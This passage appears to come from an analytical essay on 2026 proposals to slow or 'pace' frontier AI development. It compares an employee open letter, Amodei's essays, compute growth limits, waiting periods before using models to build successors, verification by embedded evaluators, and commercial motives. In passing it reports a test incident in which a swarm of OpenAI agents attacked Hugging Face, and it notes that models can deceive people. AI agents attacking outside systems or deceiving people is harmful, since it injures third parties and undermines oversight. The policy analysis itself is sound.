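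The signatories want the US government to back international work on technical methods and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and adds that the signatories believe the world now lacks such tools. They worry that competition will push companies into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

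Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* points out that the signatories want to prepare for later coordination, not to change the pace now. Their request is not a growth limit, since it names neither a quantity to limit nor a permitted rate. Anyone who built the tools could use the earlier designs for compute accounts and chip inspections, but could also measure something else, such as how much research AI systems do without people.

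The signatories want to build on existing efforts to monitor releases of leading models. Those efforts would not be enough for a growth limit, because a release comes after training has finished. Inspectors would need to know the size of a training run before it starts or while it is under way, even if the company never releases the model.

Anthropic had made a related suggestion in June 2026. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company raised the possibility of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI and pointed to arms control agreements. Baker had studied that comparison in detail, but this is weak evidence that Baker's work influenced Anthropic, since anyone thinking about rival states and a dangerous technology is likely to think of nuclear treaties.

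### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
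- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Like OpenAI's 2023 sentence on compute, the second step would have leading developers agree to limit a rate. But Amodei's step applies to progress, which is much harder to define than a countable quantity like compute. His outline gives no permitted rate, and the word "unchecked" could still allow fast progress that evaluators have examined. The Chilean newspaper La Tercera, in *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, describes the plan as speed limits that require tests and safeguards before a model crosses certain levels of capability.

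Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is probably one obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit their output. The same problem would affect the agreement between developers that Altman suggested.

For verification, Amodei relies on evaluators who work inside a company, where they can inspect its training process and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether companies follow the practices they claim to. These evaluators could read a company's compute records without the firmware that Shavit proposed. But a government that refuses to let foreigners work inside its laboratories would need something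 closer to Shavit's design.

Amodei does support restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express. Like the 2022 export controls, these restrictions would not slow American developers.

#### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei (2026) added detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He again rejects a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* describes the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted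 a wait of only 14 days for itself.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. The proposed law's 90-day wait would leave each model only 30 days to work on its successor, which would remove most of the feedback. Most of it would remain under Anthropic's rule, because a 14-day wait would leave 106 days. Neither rule limits the size of the successor's training run, which could be twice or ten times as large as the last one.

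A growth limit has the opposite gap because it restricts the size of the training run but allows AI systems to look for better training methods without delay. In the earlier example, the limit caused no delay if algorithmic progress rose from threefold to sixfold a year. If AI systems speed up research on methods as much as Amodei fears, a limit on compute alone would leave much of the problem unaddressed. This may be why the 2026 proposals concentrate on automated research, though neither Amodei nor the employees give that reason in their central requests.

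Parekh also reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they grow about 20 per cent in six weeks. The delay slows compute growth only if Anthropic does not use the time to prepare a correspondingly larger run.

OpenAI's own restrictions in the summer of 2026 show a similar problem. The company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* found from the company's chart that OpenAI had moved the compute to other work instead of leaving it idle. Pachocki's view, reported in the headline, is closer to the idea behind a growth limit than Amodei's outline is, but it does not specify a permitted speed.

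Plan A, from Kokotajlo's team, contains the clearest limit on compute growth among the 2026 proposals. It also has the best documented personal connection to the debate before 2023, because Kokotajlo took part in that debate. His participation does not show which earlier works led his team to choose a limit on growth.

### Other accounts of why developers want to slow down

Amodei gives the earlier work little credit. He writes that people had suggested pausing or slowing AI "as far back as 2023", linking to the pause letter, and that doing so made little sense then. This account leaves out Grace's essay and everything before it. He says two recent developments changed his mind: AI's growing role in building AI, and a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

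He objects to slowing down in 2023 because researchers would have had too little to study. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Soares had taken the opposite view in his comments on Altman's draft. He thought there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on if capability research stopped immediately, such as finding out what happens inside a model.

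A growth limit adopted in 2023 would have tested this disagreement. If it had let training compute double once a year from GPT-4's release, starting at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nobody could have trained a model with Grok 4's compute until late 2027. Alignment researchers would have had more time but would have spent it on smaller models. Whether the extra time would have outweighed that drawback depends on how much they could have learned from those models. Stein-Perlman thought time becomes more valuable later for the same reason.

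Journalists also tend to explain the calls of 2026 by recent events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credits that summer's leaps in capability. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, points to the hacking incidents, a much-discussed resignation from Anthropic, and two American companies' lead over everyone else. These events explain why many people became receptive at the same time, but not where the proposed remedies came from, so the earlier research may still have had some influence.

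Commercial interest is another possible motive. Romero notes that some readers consider Amodei's essay marketing for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on growth could serve such a company particularly well, because if every developer may only double its own largest run each year, whoever starts with the largest run keeps its lead. Setting the same maximum run size for all developers would let the others catch up, so a company's preference between these two rules would be better evidence of its motives than its support for pacing in general.
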